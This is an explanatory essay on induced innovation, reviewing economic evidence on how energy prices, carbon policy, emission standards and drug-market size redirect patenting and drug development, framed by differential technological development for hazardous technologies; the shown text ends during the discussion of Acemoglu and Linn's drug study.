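# How strongly prices and subsidies redirect research and invention: the measured effects and what they imply for hazardous technologies

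## What does it mean to redirect invention, and how is it measured?

Induced innovation is invention that happens because a price, a market or a policy changed the reward for it. When petrol becomes expensive, carmakers have more reason to work on engines that burn less of it. Companies likewise have more reason to test drugs for a rare disease when a government pays part of the cost. Economists have written about such responses since the 1930s and in recent decades have measured them, mostly in energy and medicine. Their measurements are evidence of how far a society can choose what its inventors work on.

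That question matters to anyone worried about dangerous inventions. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point reach capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. In the semi-anarchic default condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from acting, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and at least a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so would badly harm them. Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question.

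One of the responses he discusses is differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He would discourage work on laser isotope separation, which could make weapons-grade uranium easier to produce, and encourage better monitoring of disease outbreaks. This can be worth doing even if every possible technology arrives eventually, because the protection might arrive first. Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), who present their own version of the idea in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, point out that it assumes somebody can foresee what a technology will do and somebody can change when it arrives relative to others. The economics of induced innovation offers little help with foresight but a good deal with timing. The scientist and writer Michael Nielsen (2024) describes the task as aligning a liberal society's institutions, above all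 the market, with differential technological development. Taxes and subsidies are poor tools for that task if researchers barely respond to rewards.

### From Hicks to directed technical change

The theory that prices redirect invention began with John Hicks (1932), who asked in *Distribution and Economic Progress*, a chapter of *The Theory of Wages*, why so many inventions save labour and so few save capital. (Wireless was the standard example of one that saves capital, and he had trouble finding others.) He settled on relative prices as the explanation. Capital in Europe had grown faster than the workforce for centuries, so labour had become relatively expensive, and he argued that a change in relative prices is "a spur to invention, and to invention of a particular kind". He also considered whether the pattern was an illusion, because labour-saving machines cause more friction and so get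 noticed, or whether the physical sciences happened to favour machinery, but neither explanation satisfied him.

Hicks called the inventions that follow from a price change "induced" and all others "autonomous". He also noticed that some induced inventions are profitable only at the new prices, while others would have been profitable at the old prices too, if anyone had known of them. This distinction matters for policy because if the price falls back, firms drop the methods that were profitable only while it was high but keep the others, so a temporary incentive can have a permanent effect.

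Economists in the 1960s tried to model the idea, and Daron Acemoglu's *Localized and Biased Technologies* (2014) describes the problems they met. Charles Kennedy had proposed in 1964 that firms could make labour productive faster only by making capital productive more slowly. In the model, each firm picked whichever mix cut its costs fastest at that moment, but nobody could explain why a firm would do this instead of maximising its profits over time. Having firms maximise profits over time failed as well. Once a firm chooses its technology along with its labour and machines, doubling everything more than doubles output, and under perfect competition the firm's problem has no sensible solution. In the 1990s, theorists solved this by separating the inventors from the users. In their models of directed technical change, companies develop the machines that promise them the most profit and sell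 them as monopolists to many competing producers.

Two forces determine where invention goes, and they can pull in opposite directions. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2001) calls them the price effect and the market size effect. The price effect favors inventions that help produce goods dependent on a scarce input, because those goods are expensive and the invention earns more per sale. The market size effect favors inventions that work with an abundant input, because more users means more copies sold.

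Which input attracts more invention depends on how easily producers can replace one input with the other. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which producers change the ratio of two inputs when the relative price changes by one per cent. Suppose the supply of fuel falls by 10 per cent while the supply of machines stays the same. With an elasticity of 0.5, fuel is hard to replace. Its price has to rise by about 23 per cent before users make do with the smaller supply, and they spend about 11 per cent more on fuel, so inventors gain more by finding ways to get more out of each litre. With an elasticity of 2, the price has to rise by only about 5 per cent, spending on fuel falls by about 5 per cent, and inventors gain more by improving the machines. Acemoglu shows that in both cases the new technology ends up lowering the demand for fuel relative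 to machines. In theory, then, whether a more expensive input attracts research into using it depends on the industry, and economists have to estimate the size of the response from data.

For medicines the theory is simpler, because an increase in the number of patients enlarges the market and nothing pulls the other way. Acemoglu and Joshua Linn (2003), in *Market Size in Innovation*, trace the idea to Jacob Schmookler, who in 1966 gave two chapters of a book the title "The amount of invention is governed by the extent of the market". Their own model fits in a few lines. Let π be the yearly profit from owning the best drug of some type, which is proportional to the market for it. Let z be the total research spending on that type, δ the rate at which each unit of spending yields a better drug, and r the interest rate. The owner enjoys π only until a rival overtakes, so owning the best drug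 is worth V = π / (r + δz). Companies keep entering until a unit of spending earns back exactly what it cost, which means δV = 1. Put the two together and research spending is

z = π − r/δ

In this model, a larger market raises spending at least in proportion, since z is smaller than π and both grow by the same amount. Real research probably runs into diminishing returns sooner than the model implies, because researchers pursue the easier ideas first, so the formula is better as a benchmark than as a forecast.

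The profitable direction for invention is not necessarily a good one. Acemoglu argues in *Distorted Innovation* that differences in profit margins, and harms or benefits to outsiders, can systematically distort the direction of invention. A technique that endangers strangers is a clear case of such harm.

### Rate and direction, push and pull

Suppose a government subsidises solar power and solar patents go up. The subsidy may have drawn in people who would otherwise have done no research, which raises the total rate of invention. Or it may have moved engineers from gas turbines to solar cells, which changes the direction of invention. Economists call the resulting loss of turbine research crowding out. Or laboratories may be relabelling work they had already planned, describing it in words that fit the subsidy, in which case neither the rate nor the direction of invention has changed.

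Which of these outcomes is desirable depends on the purpose. A health ministry that wants more cures overall has to count crowding out as a loss. Somebody who wants fewer people working on a hazardous technique can be satisfied if researchers move to something safer, even if total research does not grow. Relabelling doesn't help the ministry, and it does harm in the hazardous case because the work continues under a more innocent name.

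Incentives also differ in what they pay for. A push incentive, such as a grant or tax credit, pays towards the cost of research. A pull incentive, such as a prize, a promise to buy or a bigger market, rewards a result. High energy prices count as pull, even though nobody designed them as an incentive, because they reward only those who succeed in selling efficient engines. The inventor bears the risk of failure under a pull incentive, while a push incentive shifts it to the funder. Deterrents, here meaning taxes, legal liability and the withdrawal of funds, discourage a line of research by lowering its reward or raising its cost.

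The same incentive will not produce the same response in every industry. *Induced innovation in energy technologies and systems* (Grubb, Drummond and colleagues, 2021), a review of more than 200 studies, reports that drug and information technology companies typically spend 10 to 15 per cent of their turnover on research and development, while energy suppliers have traditionally spent less than 1 per cent. A successful new drug is a distinct product that can earn enormous profits, whereas a new kind of power station sells the same electricity as the old one, in a market that incumbents dominate. These differences are one reason to be careful about applying estimates from energy to medicine, let alone to a field that nobody has measured.

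### Elasticities, and why they resist comparison

Most of the numbers are elasticities, the percentage change in inventive output for a 1 per cent change in a price, market size or budget. In the standard illustration, from Grubb and colleagues, an elasticity of 0.5 means that a 10 per cent rise in the energy price goes with 5 per cent more patents. A field that produced 200 patents a year would produce 210.

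Multiplying the elasticity by the percentage change in price is accurate only for small changes. If the elasticity stays at 0.5, patents grow with the square root of the price, so doubling the price raises patents by about 41 per cent, and doubling patents requires a fourfold price. Halving patents would require a price cut of three quarters, assuming inventors respond to falling prices just as they do to rising ones. Evidence on rising prices cannot establish that assumption.

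Elasticities for patents, clinical trials and approved drugs can't be compared directly to see which field responds most, because the projects added by a larger market differ from the average one. Companies run the promising trials first, so a larger market adds those that were just short of worthwhile. Suppose 100 trials yield ten approvals, and a 10 per cent larger market adds five trials, each with half the usual chance of success. Trials rise by 5 per cent and approvals by 2.5 per cent, so the elasticity is 0.5 for trials and 0.25 for approvals. A high failure rate, the usual explanation for this gap, would not create it alone. If a constant one in ten trials led to an approval, 5 per cent more trials would mean 5 per cent more approvals, and the two elasticities would be equal. Approvals can also rise by more than trials, when a larger market leads a company to finish a project it would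 have shelved.

The denominator of the elasticity also varies. A 10 per cent rise in the price of energy is not equivalent to a 10 per cent rise in the number of patients, and neither necessarily raises an inventor's expected profit by 10 per cent. The elasticity also depends on the period over which it is measured. In David Popp's 2002 study of US energy patents, which Grubb and colleagues summarise, the long-run elasticity was five to ten times the short-run one.

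Even two patent elasticities may measure different things. Some researchers count the patents in a field, while others use the field's share of all patents, which is closer to a measure of direction. Ley and colleagues, in a study covered by the same review, did both for green patents in 18 countries and estimated elasticities of 0.34 for the count and 0.48 for the share. Taken at face value, the higher elasticity for the share implies that total patenting fell as energy prices rose.

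### What the counts leave out

Records of research spending are too coarse to be a good measure of redirection. Lerner and Seru (2017), in *The Use and Misuse of Patent Data*, point out that US companies need to report research spending only when it is "material", and seldom break it down by product. Spending is also an input, so it doesn't show how much invention results. Between 2001 and 2011 Nokia spent more than three times as much on research as Apple did, yet Apple became the more successful company.

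So economists turned to patents, which are numerous, dated, and sorted by the patent office into narrow technical classes. For air pollution, for example, US spending figures lump all pollutants together, while patent classes separate devices that control nitrogen oxides from those that control sulphur dioxide (Popp 2003, *Lessons From Patents*). Patents sorted by application date also track research activity fairly well.

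The economist Zvi Griliches helped make patent data respectable, but he was wary of them. In *Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators*, Griliches (1990) called patent statistics a "mirage" in a "desert of data". His main worry was that a plain count gives every patent equal weight, though many protect trivial improvements and a few are worth a fortune. Patent offices also differ in strictness. By the figures he cites, France at one time granted over 90 per cent of applications and Germany 35 per cent. Patents are also classified by technical function, which often has little to do with purpose. One US subclass for dispensing liquids held both a water pistol and a holy water dispenser. When the US Patent Office sorted its patents by industry, it also counted Japanese car engines under aircraft, which made Japan appear to have a booming aircraft business.

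Researchers can partly correct for differences in the value of patents. One method uses patent families, which are the sets of patents that inventors file on a single invention in different countries. Counting families avoids counting an invention more than once. Keeping only families that span at least two countries excludes many inventions that their own inventors thought hardly worth protecting, though it also excludes good ones meant for a single home market. Another method is to weight each patent by the number of later patents that cite it, on the theory that inventors build on what is useful. However, citations take years to accumulate, and *Patent citations reexamined* notes that citation counts have inflated substantially over time, so citations from different decades are not equivalent.

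Patents applied for shortly before a database closes are often granted only afterwards, so the data show a false decline in the final years. Lerner and Seru compared a standard database that ended in 2006 with records that ran to 2012. The shortfall was worst for the most recent years and varied by technology, industry and region, and the usual corrections removed only part of it. This is a problem for studies of new subsidies, because the years after the subsidy are the ones with missing patents.

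Patent counts also miss inventions that are never patented. A patent obliges its owner to publish the invention, and many firms prefer secrecy, though Popp notes that this varies by industry. The gap could be severe for hazardous work, because a military laboratory or a company that fears a scandal has strong reasons to stay out of the public record. Patent offices also have no class for dangerous inventions. If a deterrent made patents in a risky field disappear, we could not tell from the count whether researchers had stopped the work or only stopped publishing it.

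In medicine, invention can also be measured closer to the point where it reaches patients, through clinical trials and drug approvals. Registers of clinical trials show which diseases companies are committing serious money to, but they leave out the earlier laboratory work, and a simple count gives a small early trial the same weight as a large late one. Approvals by a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) mark products that doctors can prescribe, but they come many years after the decisions that led to them and may mix new medicines with copies. The new drugs in Acemoglu and Linn's headline result include generics, which responded to market size more strongly than original drugs did. Acemoglu and Linn also looked at patents, but the positive relation they found there was too weak to distinguish from chance, possibly because patents are hard to match to types of drug.

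Publications are the usual measure for academic science. They cover basic research that nobody would patent, but they miss most of the research companies do in private. They are also the easiest measure to relabel, since researchers can add a new keyword to an abstract without changing the research itself.

All of these measures count activity rather than the results a society wants, such as cheaper clean power or fewer deaths. Grubb and colleagues found 27 quantitative studies of how energy and carbon prices affect patents, but only three of how those prices affect the cost or performance of the technology.

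### Why cause is hard to establish

To know what an incentive did, one would need to see the counterfactual, the same world without the incentive. Comparing fields that had large rewards with fields that had small ones is a poor substitute, because inventions partly determine the rewards. As Acemoglu and Linn put it, "better products will have bigger markets". A breakthrough in heart medicine leads to both more heart drugs and more spending on them, which can make it look as if the spending led to the drugs. This is less of a problem with energy prices, since a single inventor hardly affects the price of oil. But a government worried about expensive oil may also fund energy research and tighten efficiency rules at the same time, which makes the effect of prices hard to isolate. Acemoglu and Linn accept that the early studies of energy prices fit the theory, but deny that they establish causation.

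Timing also makes the response harder to measure. Firms invest for the market they expect, so research can come before the reward, and comparing this year's patents with this year's price may show little effect even when the response is large. Drug approvals also lag behind incentives, since an approval today reflects choices made long ago, under prices and scientific knowledge that have since changed. Popp reports evidence that research within a field becomes less productive as it goes on, so a lasting price rise can set off a burst of invention that later fades, and an average over a long period would hide that burst.

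The best remedy is a natural experiment, an event that changed the reward for reasons unrelated to the science. Acemoglu and Linn used the ageing of the American population. They worked out how much people of each age use each type of drug, held that pattern fixed, and calculated how the population's actual ageing alone would have changed the potential market for each type. When a large generation enters middle age, the market for drugs that middle-aged people take grows because of births decades earlier, regardless of what chemists have discovered since. They also checked whether drug types with growing markets had already been on a rising trend, and whether motives other than profit could explain the result.

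A law that raises the reward for treating some diseases but not similar ones can also serve as a natural experiment, provided lawmakers did not choose those diseases because treatments were already on the way, which is often doubtful. Even a clean natural experiment measures only the effect of the kind of change that took place. For example, companies can foresee the slow aging of a population decades ahead, which gives them time to plan that a sudden tax or ban would not.

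## Do energy prices and clean-energy subsidies change what inventors work on?

The oil crises of the 1970s gave economists a large test of induced innovation. Private American inventors filed 10 successful patent applications for solar energy in 1972, 104 in 1974 and 367 in 1977, but only 26 in 1990. The timing doesn't match the crisis perfectly, since the count had already reached 36 in 1973 and the Arab oil embargo began only in October of that year. Still, patents on most energy technologies jumped in the same few years.

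### The oil shocks and American patents

Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, used US patents from 1970 to 1994 to express this pattern as an elasticity. He measured each technology by its share of all successful applications from Americans because, for reasons unrelated to energy, the total fell from about 55,000 in 1971 to 32,000 in 1985, then rose to 59,000 in 1990. He also assumed that inventors predict energy prices from past prices, giving more weight to recent years, and he estimated from the data how quickly the weight declines for older years.

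The long-run elasticity for 11 technologies was 0.354, so a lasting 10 per cent rise in energy prices raises their share of patents by about 3.5 per cent. Each year's price has 0.829 times the weight of the following year's, so about 17 per cent of the eventual effect occurs in the year of the price rise, half within four years and 85 per cent within ten. Popp describes this as fast, which it is for an industry that builds slowly, but the elasticity over a single year is only about 0.06.

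The estimate depends on how one accounts for the knowledge that inventors already have. Solar patents peaked in 1977, while energy prices kept rising until 1981. Popp attributes the early fall to diminishing returns. He rejects fading political support as the cause because the decline began under President Carter, when support for energy research was at its height. He measured how much useful knowledge was available by how often later patents in a field cited those granted in a given year, adjusting for the number of later patents. In most of the technologies, newer patents were less likely to be cited than older ones.

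Without this correction, a researcher would see high prices alongside falling patent counts in the late 1970s and conclude that prices do little. A steady downward trend can't replace the correction, because good ideas run out fastest when many people are looking for them, which is also when prices are high. In the draft version of the paper, *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (Popp, 1999), replacing the citation measure with a trend made the apparent effect of prices on energy-saving technologies negative. So even the sign of the result depends on citations being a fair measure of the state of knowledge. The size of the effect also differed in the draft, which covered a wider set of technologies. There, the effects of the current and previous years' prices added up to 0.59, compared with the published 0.354.

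In the draft, changes in energy prices moved patenting by 3.4 per cent in an average year. Changes in the usefulness of existing knowledge, which affects what inventors can discover at the time, moved it by 6.8 per cent, about twice as much.

The draft also split the technologies into those that supply energy, such as solar and wind, and those that save it, such as heat pumps. Patents on energy supply jumped in the same year as the price and then mostly fell back, with an elasticity of 1.08 for the current price and −0.89 for the previous year's. Popp suspects that inventors already had many of these ideas and patented them once they could make money. If he is right, part of the surge after 1973 was a change in when people patented rather than in what they could invent.

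### Air conditioners and water heaters

In *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change*, Newell, Jaffe and Stavins (1999) studied the models of home appliances on sale in the United States between 1958 and 1993, rather than the inventions that inventors thought worth patenting. They separated three kinds of change. The first is the overall rate of progress, meaning how quickly manufacturers become able to make a better appliance for the same money. The second is the direction of progress, meaning whether it favours efficiency over other features, such as a low purchase price. The third is a change in which models manufacturers sell, out of those they already know how to make.

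Energy prices had no visible effect on the overall rate of innovation. They did affect its direction for some products, and they clearly affected which models manufacturers offered, especially after the government required labels showing buyers how much energy an appliance used. Most of the response came within five years. If energy prices had stayed at their 1973 level, the average air conditioner or gas water heater on sale in 1993 would have been between a quarter and a half less efficient. But a large part of the improvement in efficiency happened over time regardless of energy prices.

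Air conditioners also provide rare evidence on falling prices. As real energy prices fell in the 1960s, air conditioner technology moved away from efficiency, and after the oil shocks it moved back. Technology therefore seems to have responded to price changes in both directions, at least for this product.

Popp made a related calculation for 13 energy-intensive industries. When energy prices rose, about one-third of the fall in these industries' energy use came from new technology that the higher prices had induced. The rest came from using less energy with their existing technology.

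### Carmakers and the price of fuel

Cars provide better evidence than the patent shares or the appliances on whether clean research replaces dirty research inside the same company, because the same firms can work on electric motors or petrol engines. *Carbon taxes, path dependency and directed technical change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) covered 80 countries over several decades. It counted patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and those on the internal combustion engine as dirty.

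Carmakers sell all over the world, so the fuel price in a firm's home country is a poor measure of what its customers pay. The economists therefore estimated a fuel price for each firm using its earlier patents, reasoning that a company protects an invention where it hopes to sell it. If a firm had filed 80 per cent of its patents in Germany and 20 per cent in the United States, they gave the German fuel price a weight of 80 per cent and the American price a weight of 20 per cent. For some large carmakers they could compare these shares with actual sales, and the two were highly correlated.

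Suppose fuel costs the same in both countries, and then the German price rises by 10 per cent. The firm's fuel price rises by 8 per cent, while that of a rival with the opposite pattern rises by 2 per cent. If the first firm's clean patents then grow faster than the rival's, something that affected every firm that year, such as a new battery chemistry, cannot explain the difference. The firms also cannot change their exposure in response to the price, because it is based on patents they filed earlier.

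One study found that firms facing higher fuel prices filed more clean patents and fewer dirty ones. Rozendaal and Vollebergh (2025), who later studied the same industry in *Policy-induced innovation in clean technologies*, put the earlier study's elasticities at around 1.0 for clean patents and −0.5 for dirty ones. With those elasticities, a fuel price about 59 per cent higher would double the ratio of clean to dirty patents, not counting any later effects.

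Those later effects come from path dependence. Aghion and colleagues found that firms kept patenting the kind of technology, clean or dirty, that they had patented before. Knowledge spilling over from other inventors had a similar effect. At first this works against a carbon tax, because combustion engines had a head start of many decades. But each clean patent makes the next one more likely, so the effect of a tax builds up. Aghion and colleagues simulated how much carbon taxes would have to rise for clean technology to overtake dirty technology. After that, path dependence keeps clean technology ahead even if governments relax the policy, which is the main argument for a strong push early on. The tax required in such a simulation depends heavily on the elasticities used.

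### What survives a second look

Rozendaal and Vollebergh followed 3,646 patent holders from 2000 to 2016 and kept only inventions with patent applications in Europe, Japan and the United States. They separated the tax on fuel from the price before tax, because earlier work suggests that drivers respond more to taxes. They also added to the analysis the rules that limit how much carbon dioxide a manufacturer's new cars may emit on average.

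Earlier studies had found no effect of such rules on clean patents, and Rozendaal and Vollebergh think they know why. For much of the time the average carmaker already met the standard, so it had nothing to respond to. Carmakers also start preparing when a government announces a target, years before it takes effect. Their measure of strictness is therefore the yearly improvement that the average carmaker still has to make:

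strictness = (current emissions − target) / years left until the target applies

The required yearly cut counts as zero if the target is voluntary or if carmakers already meet it. In 2009, for example, when new cars averaged 145.7 grams per kilometre, the EU set a target of 130 grams for 2015. Carmakers had to cut 15.7 grams in six years, or about 2.6 grams a year.

The elasticity of clean patents was 0.19 for the standards (strictly, for one plus the strictness measure, to avoid taking the logarithm of zero) and 0.28 for the fuel tax. The fuel price before tax had no clear effect on clean patents. The 0.28 measures the response to the tax alone, so it can't be compared directly with the 1.0 that Aghion and colleagues found for the pump price. In this sample the tax averaged about a third of the pump price, excluding value added tax, so a 10 per cent higher tax raised the pump price by only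 about 3.4 per cent. Converted to the pump price, the elasticity is roughly 0.8, which is not far from the earlier estimate.

The agreement is less solid than it looks. When Rozendaal and Vollebergh changed how they controlled for permanent differences between firms, the results for taxes and prices changed considerably, while the result for standards held up. Some price results are also strange. A 10 per cent higher fuel price before tax was associated with almost 20 per cent fewer patents on hybrid cars, which burn less fuel and should have gained from expensive petrol. Rozendaal and Vollebergh attribute the odd path of hybrid research to changes in Japanese and Californian rules. If they are right, the price coefficients reflect more than the effect of prices.

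The finding that firms tend to keep inventing in the fields they already know, called path dependence, holds up well. A firm with 10 per cent more accumulated clean knowledge filed about 10 per cent more clean patents in the following year, and the same held for dirty knowledge and dirty patents. Some of this may only reflect that certain firms are consistently good at electric motors and others at engines. The controls for such differences rely on how much each firm patented before 2000, but almost half of the patent holders had no patents from that time.

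The fall in dirty patents is more doubtful. Only the fuel price before tax reduced them measurably, by about as much as in the earlier study. Standards and fuel taxes did not, partly because the estimates are imprecise. Converted to the pump price, the fuel-tax estimate is about −0.4, close to the −0.5 of Aghion and colleagues, but it is so uncertain that the effect could easily be zero. There is better reason to expect no fall from the standards, because carmakers could meet every standard announced in those years with combustion engines alone. The rules therefore rewarded better engines as well as electric cars. Patents on more efficient engines seem to have risen slightly with stricter standards, though much less than patents on electric vehicles.

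By their estimate, standards account for 2,041 of the 16,146 clean patents filed between 2001 and 2016, or about one in eight. They also estimated the effect of every country in the sample requiring, from 2017, that all new cars be emission-free by 2035. Multiplying the elasticity by the change in strictness, they get 19.7 per cent more clean patents, and a fuel tax would have to rise by 67 per cent to match that. The change is too large for simple multiplication to be accurate, and if the elasticity stays constant, the gain is about 14 or 15 per cent and the equivalent tax rise about 61 per cent. By either calculation, the requirement would raise clean patenting by less than a fifth, if the response to mild standards is a guide to the response to a drastic one.

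### When a fuel gets dearer, does research on it shrink?

Expensive fuel encourages inventors both to replace the fuel and to burn it more efficiently, so a tax on pollution can increase research on the polluting technology. *The Determinants of Invention in Electricity Generation Technologies* (Lanzi, Haščič and Johnstone, 2012) examines this effect using electricity patents from 11 OECD countries between 1978 and 2008. Renewable-energy patents increased with oil prices across the whole price range. Patents on more efficient fossil-fuel plants increased until oil reached about its average price for the period, then fell as it rose further. Nuclear patents did not respond to oil prices. Lanzi and colleagues conclude that inventors mainly try to save fuel when prices are low and begin to abandon it when prices are high.

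The pattern fits the theory, but the test is weak. Lanzi and colleagues had only 123 observations and did not control for changes that happened everywhere in the same year. This matters because oil prices rose in the 2000s just as governments were starting to take climate change seriously. Oil also produced less than 3 per cent of the OECD's electricity in 2010. Its price is a proxy for the price of gas, which moved with it, but not for the price of coal, the largest source of electricity.

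Ley, Stucki and Woerter used a broader sample, with 30 years of energy prices for individual industries in 18 OECD countries. As energy prices rose, the ratio of green patents to other patents grew faster than the number of green patents. This implies that other patents fell by a little over 1 per cent when energy prices were 10 per cent higher. Because green patents are a small part of the total, the number of other patents lost could exceed the number of green patents gained. Popp and Newell (2012) likewise found that companies doing more research on new energy technologies did less of other kinds. This crowding out is evidence that researchers moved from other work to energy technologies.

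### Carbon markets, rules and subsidies

Unlike a fuel price, which affects everyone who buys fuel, the European Union's carbon market applies directly only to power stations and large factories. Since 2005, they have needed a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. The market covers only plants above a certain size, so similar firms can be inside or outside it. Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016) compared such firms in *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change*. They found that the market raised low-carbon patenting by as much as 10 per cent among regulated firms, whose other patenting did not fall. Low-carbon patenting across Europe rose by only about 1 per cent, since regulated firms file a small share of these patents. Calel and Dechezleprêtre found no sign that the market had affected other firms, including those that design equipment for the regulated ones.

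So a policy can work well on the firms it covers and still hardly change the field as a whole. Car emissions standards, however, also affected firms they didn't cover. Most of the patent holders in Rozendaal and Vollebergh's sample were parts suppliers and research firms, which responded because their customers had to comply.

The form of a rule also affects what inventors try to achieve. Before 1990, US law required most new coal-fired power stations to install scrubbers that removed 90 per cent of the sulphur from their exhaust gas. Popp found in a study of scrubber patents that inventors made scrubbers cheaper to run but no better at removing sulphur, because nobody gained anything by going beyond 90 per cent. The Clean Air Act of 1990 replaced this requirement with permits that power companies could trade. Scrubber patents then declined, which would make the reform look like a failure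 if judged by patent counts alone, but the new patents improved the removal rate by 1.7 per cent a year. In 1995, power companies installed 11 units that removed at least 95 per cent of the sulphur.

Evidence on research subsidies is harder to interpret because subsidies tend to rise along with energy prices. In the least encouraging estimate, from Popp's draft, the US government had to spend over $100 million on energy research to get one additional private patent, while companies spent about $1 million per patent. But Popp left out patents held by government agencies, and from 1981 federal money went mainly to long-term, high-risk research, which may not lead to patents in the same field within a few years. Lanzi and colleagues found that public research budgets had a positive effect in renewables. At the average budget in their data, 10 per cent more funding was associated with about 1.6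 per cent more renewable patents.

The most common subsidy for installing renewable energy in Europe has been the feed-in tariff, which guarantees a fixed price for the electricity that a solar panel or wind turbine delivers to the grid. In theory, it also encourages invention by increasing demand for panels. Johnstone, Haščič and Popp (2010), in *Renewable energy policies and technological innovation*, concluded that solar power, then far from competitive, needed targeted support of this kind to attract inventors, while broader policies were enough for wind. Baum, Lööf and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Technical Change and Renewable Energies*, found the opposite in data on about 2,100 firms in 12 European countries. Solar patents rose with electricity prices and research subsidies but fell slightly with feed-in tariffs. They suggest that the tariffs encourage people to install panels more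 than they encourage companies to invent better ones.

The evidence for that explanation is thin, though it is plausible, since a guaranteed price for today's panels gives a manufacturer a reason to build factories. Baum and colleagues describe their results as associations, not firm causal effects. Their table of descriptive statistics also lists the same average, spread and maximum for feed-in tariffs as for the stock of solar patents, which must be an error. Until someone clears this up, the earlier finding that tariffs helped solar inventors seems at least as credible. Neither study measures whether the extra demand made solar panels cheaper, which matters more to the climate than the number of patents.

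### Cheap gas and the fall in clean patents after 2010

*The Economics of Climate Innovation* (Dugoua and Moscona, 2025) describes a large fall in American clean innovation during the 2010s and a dip in clean energy patents between 2011 and 2014. Shale gas may be one cause. New drilling methods greatly increased the supply of natural gas in North America, and because gas is difficult to ship overseas, its price fell there and stayed low compared with other regions. Wind turbines compete with gas-fired power stations, so cheap gas reduces the reward for inventing better turbines.

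In *Induced Innovation, Inventors, and the Energy Transition*, Dugoua and Gerarden (2023) used this difference between regions to estimate how inventors of clean electricity technologies respond to the price of gas. They calculate that raising the price of gas by the cost of the damage from its carbon emissions would increase total clean patenting by roughly one-third in the medium run. Because their estimate comes from a lasting fall in gas prices, it is also evidence that a lower reward discourages research.

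Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2023) modeled the long-run consequences of the gas boom in *Climate Change, Directed Innovation, and Energy Transition*. In their model, the boom at first reduces emissions because power companies burn gas instead of coal. But it also draws research away from clean energy, and since research is path-dependent, the loss can grow until emissions are higher than they would have been without the boom. This result depends on the model's assumptions about how strongly past research shapes later research.

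Shale gas cannot explain the whole fall, because clean car patents fell at the same time and hardly any cars run on natural gas. In Rozendaal and Vollebergh's data, clean car patents peaked in 2011. The data are complete up to 2016, so the fall is not an artefact of late patent grants. Dirty car patents had peaked in 2010, so part of the decline was not specific to clean technology. Diminishing returns of the kind Popp found after the 1970s may also have contributed. It is still unclear how much of the fall each cause explains.

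### How large is the response?

Most of the estimates lie between about 0.3 and 1. The table lists the main ones for clean or energy-related patents.

| Study | Patents | Incentive | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popp | US energy technologies, 1970–1994 (share of all patents) | Energy price | 0.35 in the long run, about 0.06 in the first year |
| Ley and colleagues | Green patents, 18 countries | Average energy price of the past five years | 0.34 |
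| Lanzi and colleagues | Renewable electricity, 11 countries | Oil price | About 0.5 at the average price |
| Aghion and colleagues | Clean car technologies, 80 countries | Fuel price including tax | About 1.0 |
| Rozendaal and Vollebergh | Clean car technologies, 2000–2016 | Fuel tax | 0.28, or about 0.8 when converted to the pump price |
| Rozendaal and Vollebergh | Clean car technologies, 2000–2016 | Emission standards | 0.19 |

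Cars are at the top of the range, plausibly because fuel is a large and visible part of the cost of driving and buyers can switch to a different car within a few years. Carmakers also spend more of their turnover on research than energy suppliers do. The higher figures may also partly reflect differences in method, because the car studies compare firms that face different prices in the same year, while Popp had to rely on prices that changed for everyone at once.

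The review by Grubb and colleagues supports the direction of these results more firmly than their size. It concludes that energy prices, carbon prices and policies that build markets all increase patenting in industry, electricity and transport, with a few exceptions. One exception is Jaffe and Palmer (1997), who found that American industries that spent more on pollution control did more research, with an elasticity of 0.15, but did not file more patents. The review covers only articles in academic journals, which are less likely to publish studies that find no effect, so the true average is probably somewhat lower than the published one. The review also isn't a fully independent check, since Popp and Dechezleprêtre co-wrote it.

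More recent work has not overturned these conclusions, but it has exposed a gap in the evidence. Dugoua and Moscona classified the articles on environmental policy that the American Economic Association's journals have published since 2011, and found that about 80 per cent focused on market-based measures such as taxes. Governments rely more on regulation, and over the past two decades they have increasingly paid for new technology directly. Most of the elasticities in the table therefore describe responses to prices, while the policies governments rely on most have been studied far less. In the one industry where Rozendaal and Vollebergh could compare prices with regulation, regulation had the more reliable effect.

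## Do larger markets bring more new drugs?

Medicine offers a cleaner test of induced innovation than energy does, because the number of people who need a type of drug can change for reasons unrelated to chemistry. Economists agree that companies bring out more new drugs where the market is larger, but their estimates of the increase range from 0.1 per cent to about 6 per cent for a market that is 1 per cent larger. Much of this gap arises because the studies define a market differently.

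### The baby boom as an experiment

The ageing of the American population gave Acemoglu and Linn their natural experiment, which covered 33 categories of prescription drugs. From a household survey of 1996 to 1998 they took the share of income that people of each age spend on each category. They then combined these fixed shares with the total income of each age group in every five-year period from 1970 to 2000:

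potential market = sum over age groups of (share of income spent on the category × total income of the age group)

Suppose that people under 30 and people between 30 and 60 each earn $1,500 billion a year in total. The young spend 0.1 per cent of their income on one type of drug and the middle-aged spend 0.3 per cent, so its potential market is $6 billion. The shares are reversed for a second type, so its potential market is also $6 billion. As the baby boomers age, $300 billion of income moves from the young to the middle-aged. The first market grows to $6.6 billion and the second shrinks to $5.4 billion.

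Acemoglu and Linn compared these changes with the number of drugs the FDA approved in each category, controlling for permanent differences between categories and for anything that affected all drugs at once. New drugs can still enlarge their own market by keeping patients alive longer, so Acemoglu and Linn also predicted the size of each age group from the size of the same generation five years earlier. The estimates fell only a little.

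In the 2004 published version, a 1 per cent larger potential market led to about 6.2 per cent more new drugs, including generics, which copy existing drugs and accounted for much of the increase. Non-generic drugs rose by 3.8 per cent. New molecular entities, which contain an active ingredient never before sold in the United States, rose by 3.5 per cent, or by 5.8 per cent when Acemoglu and Linn used the market size five years ahead. The 5.8 per cent estimate is less precise, but it suggests that companies anticipated the ageing of the population. The estimate in the 2003 working paper was 4 to 6 per cent for all new drugs, including generics.

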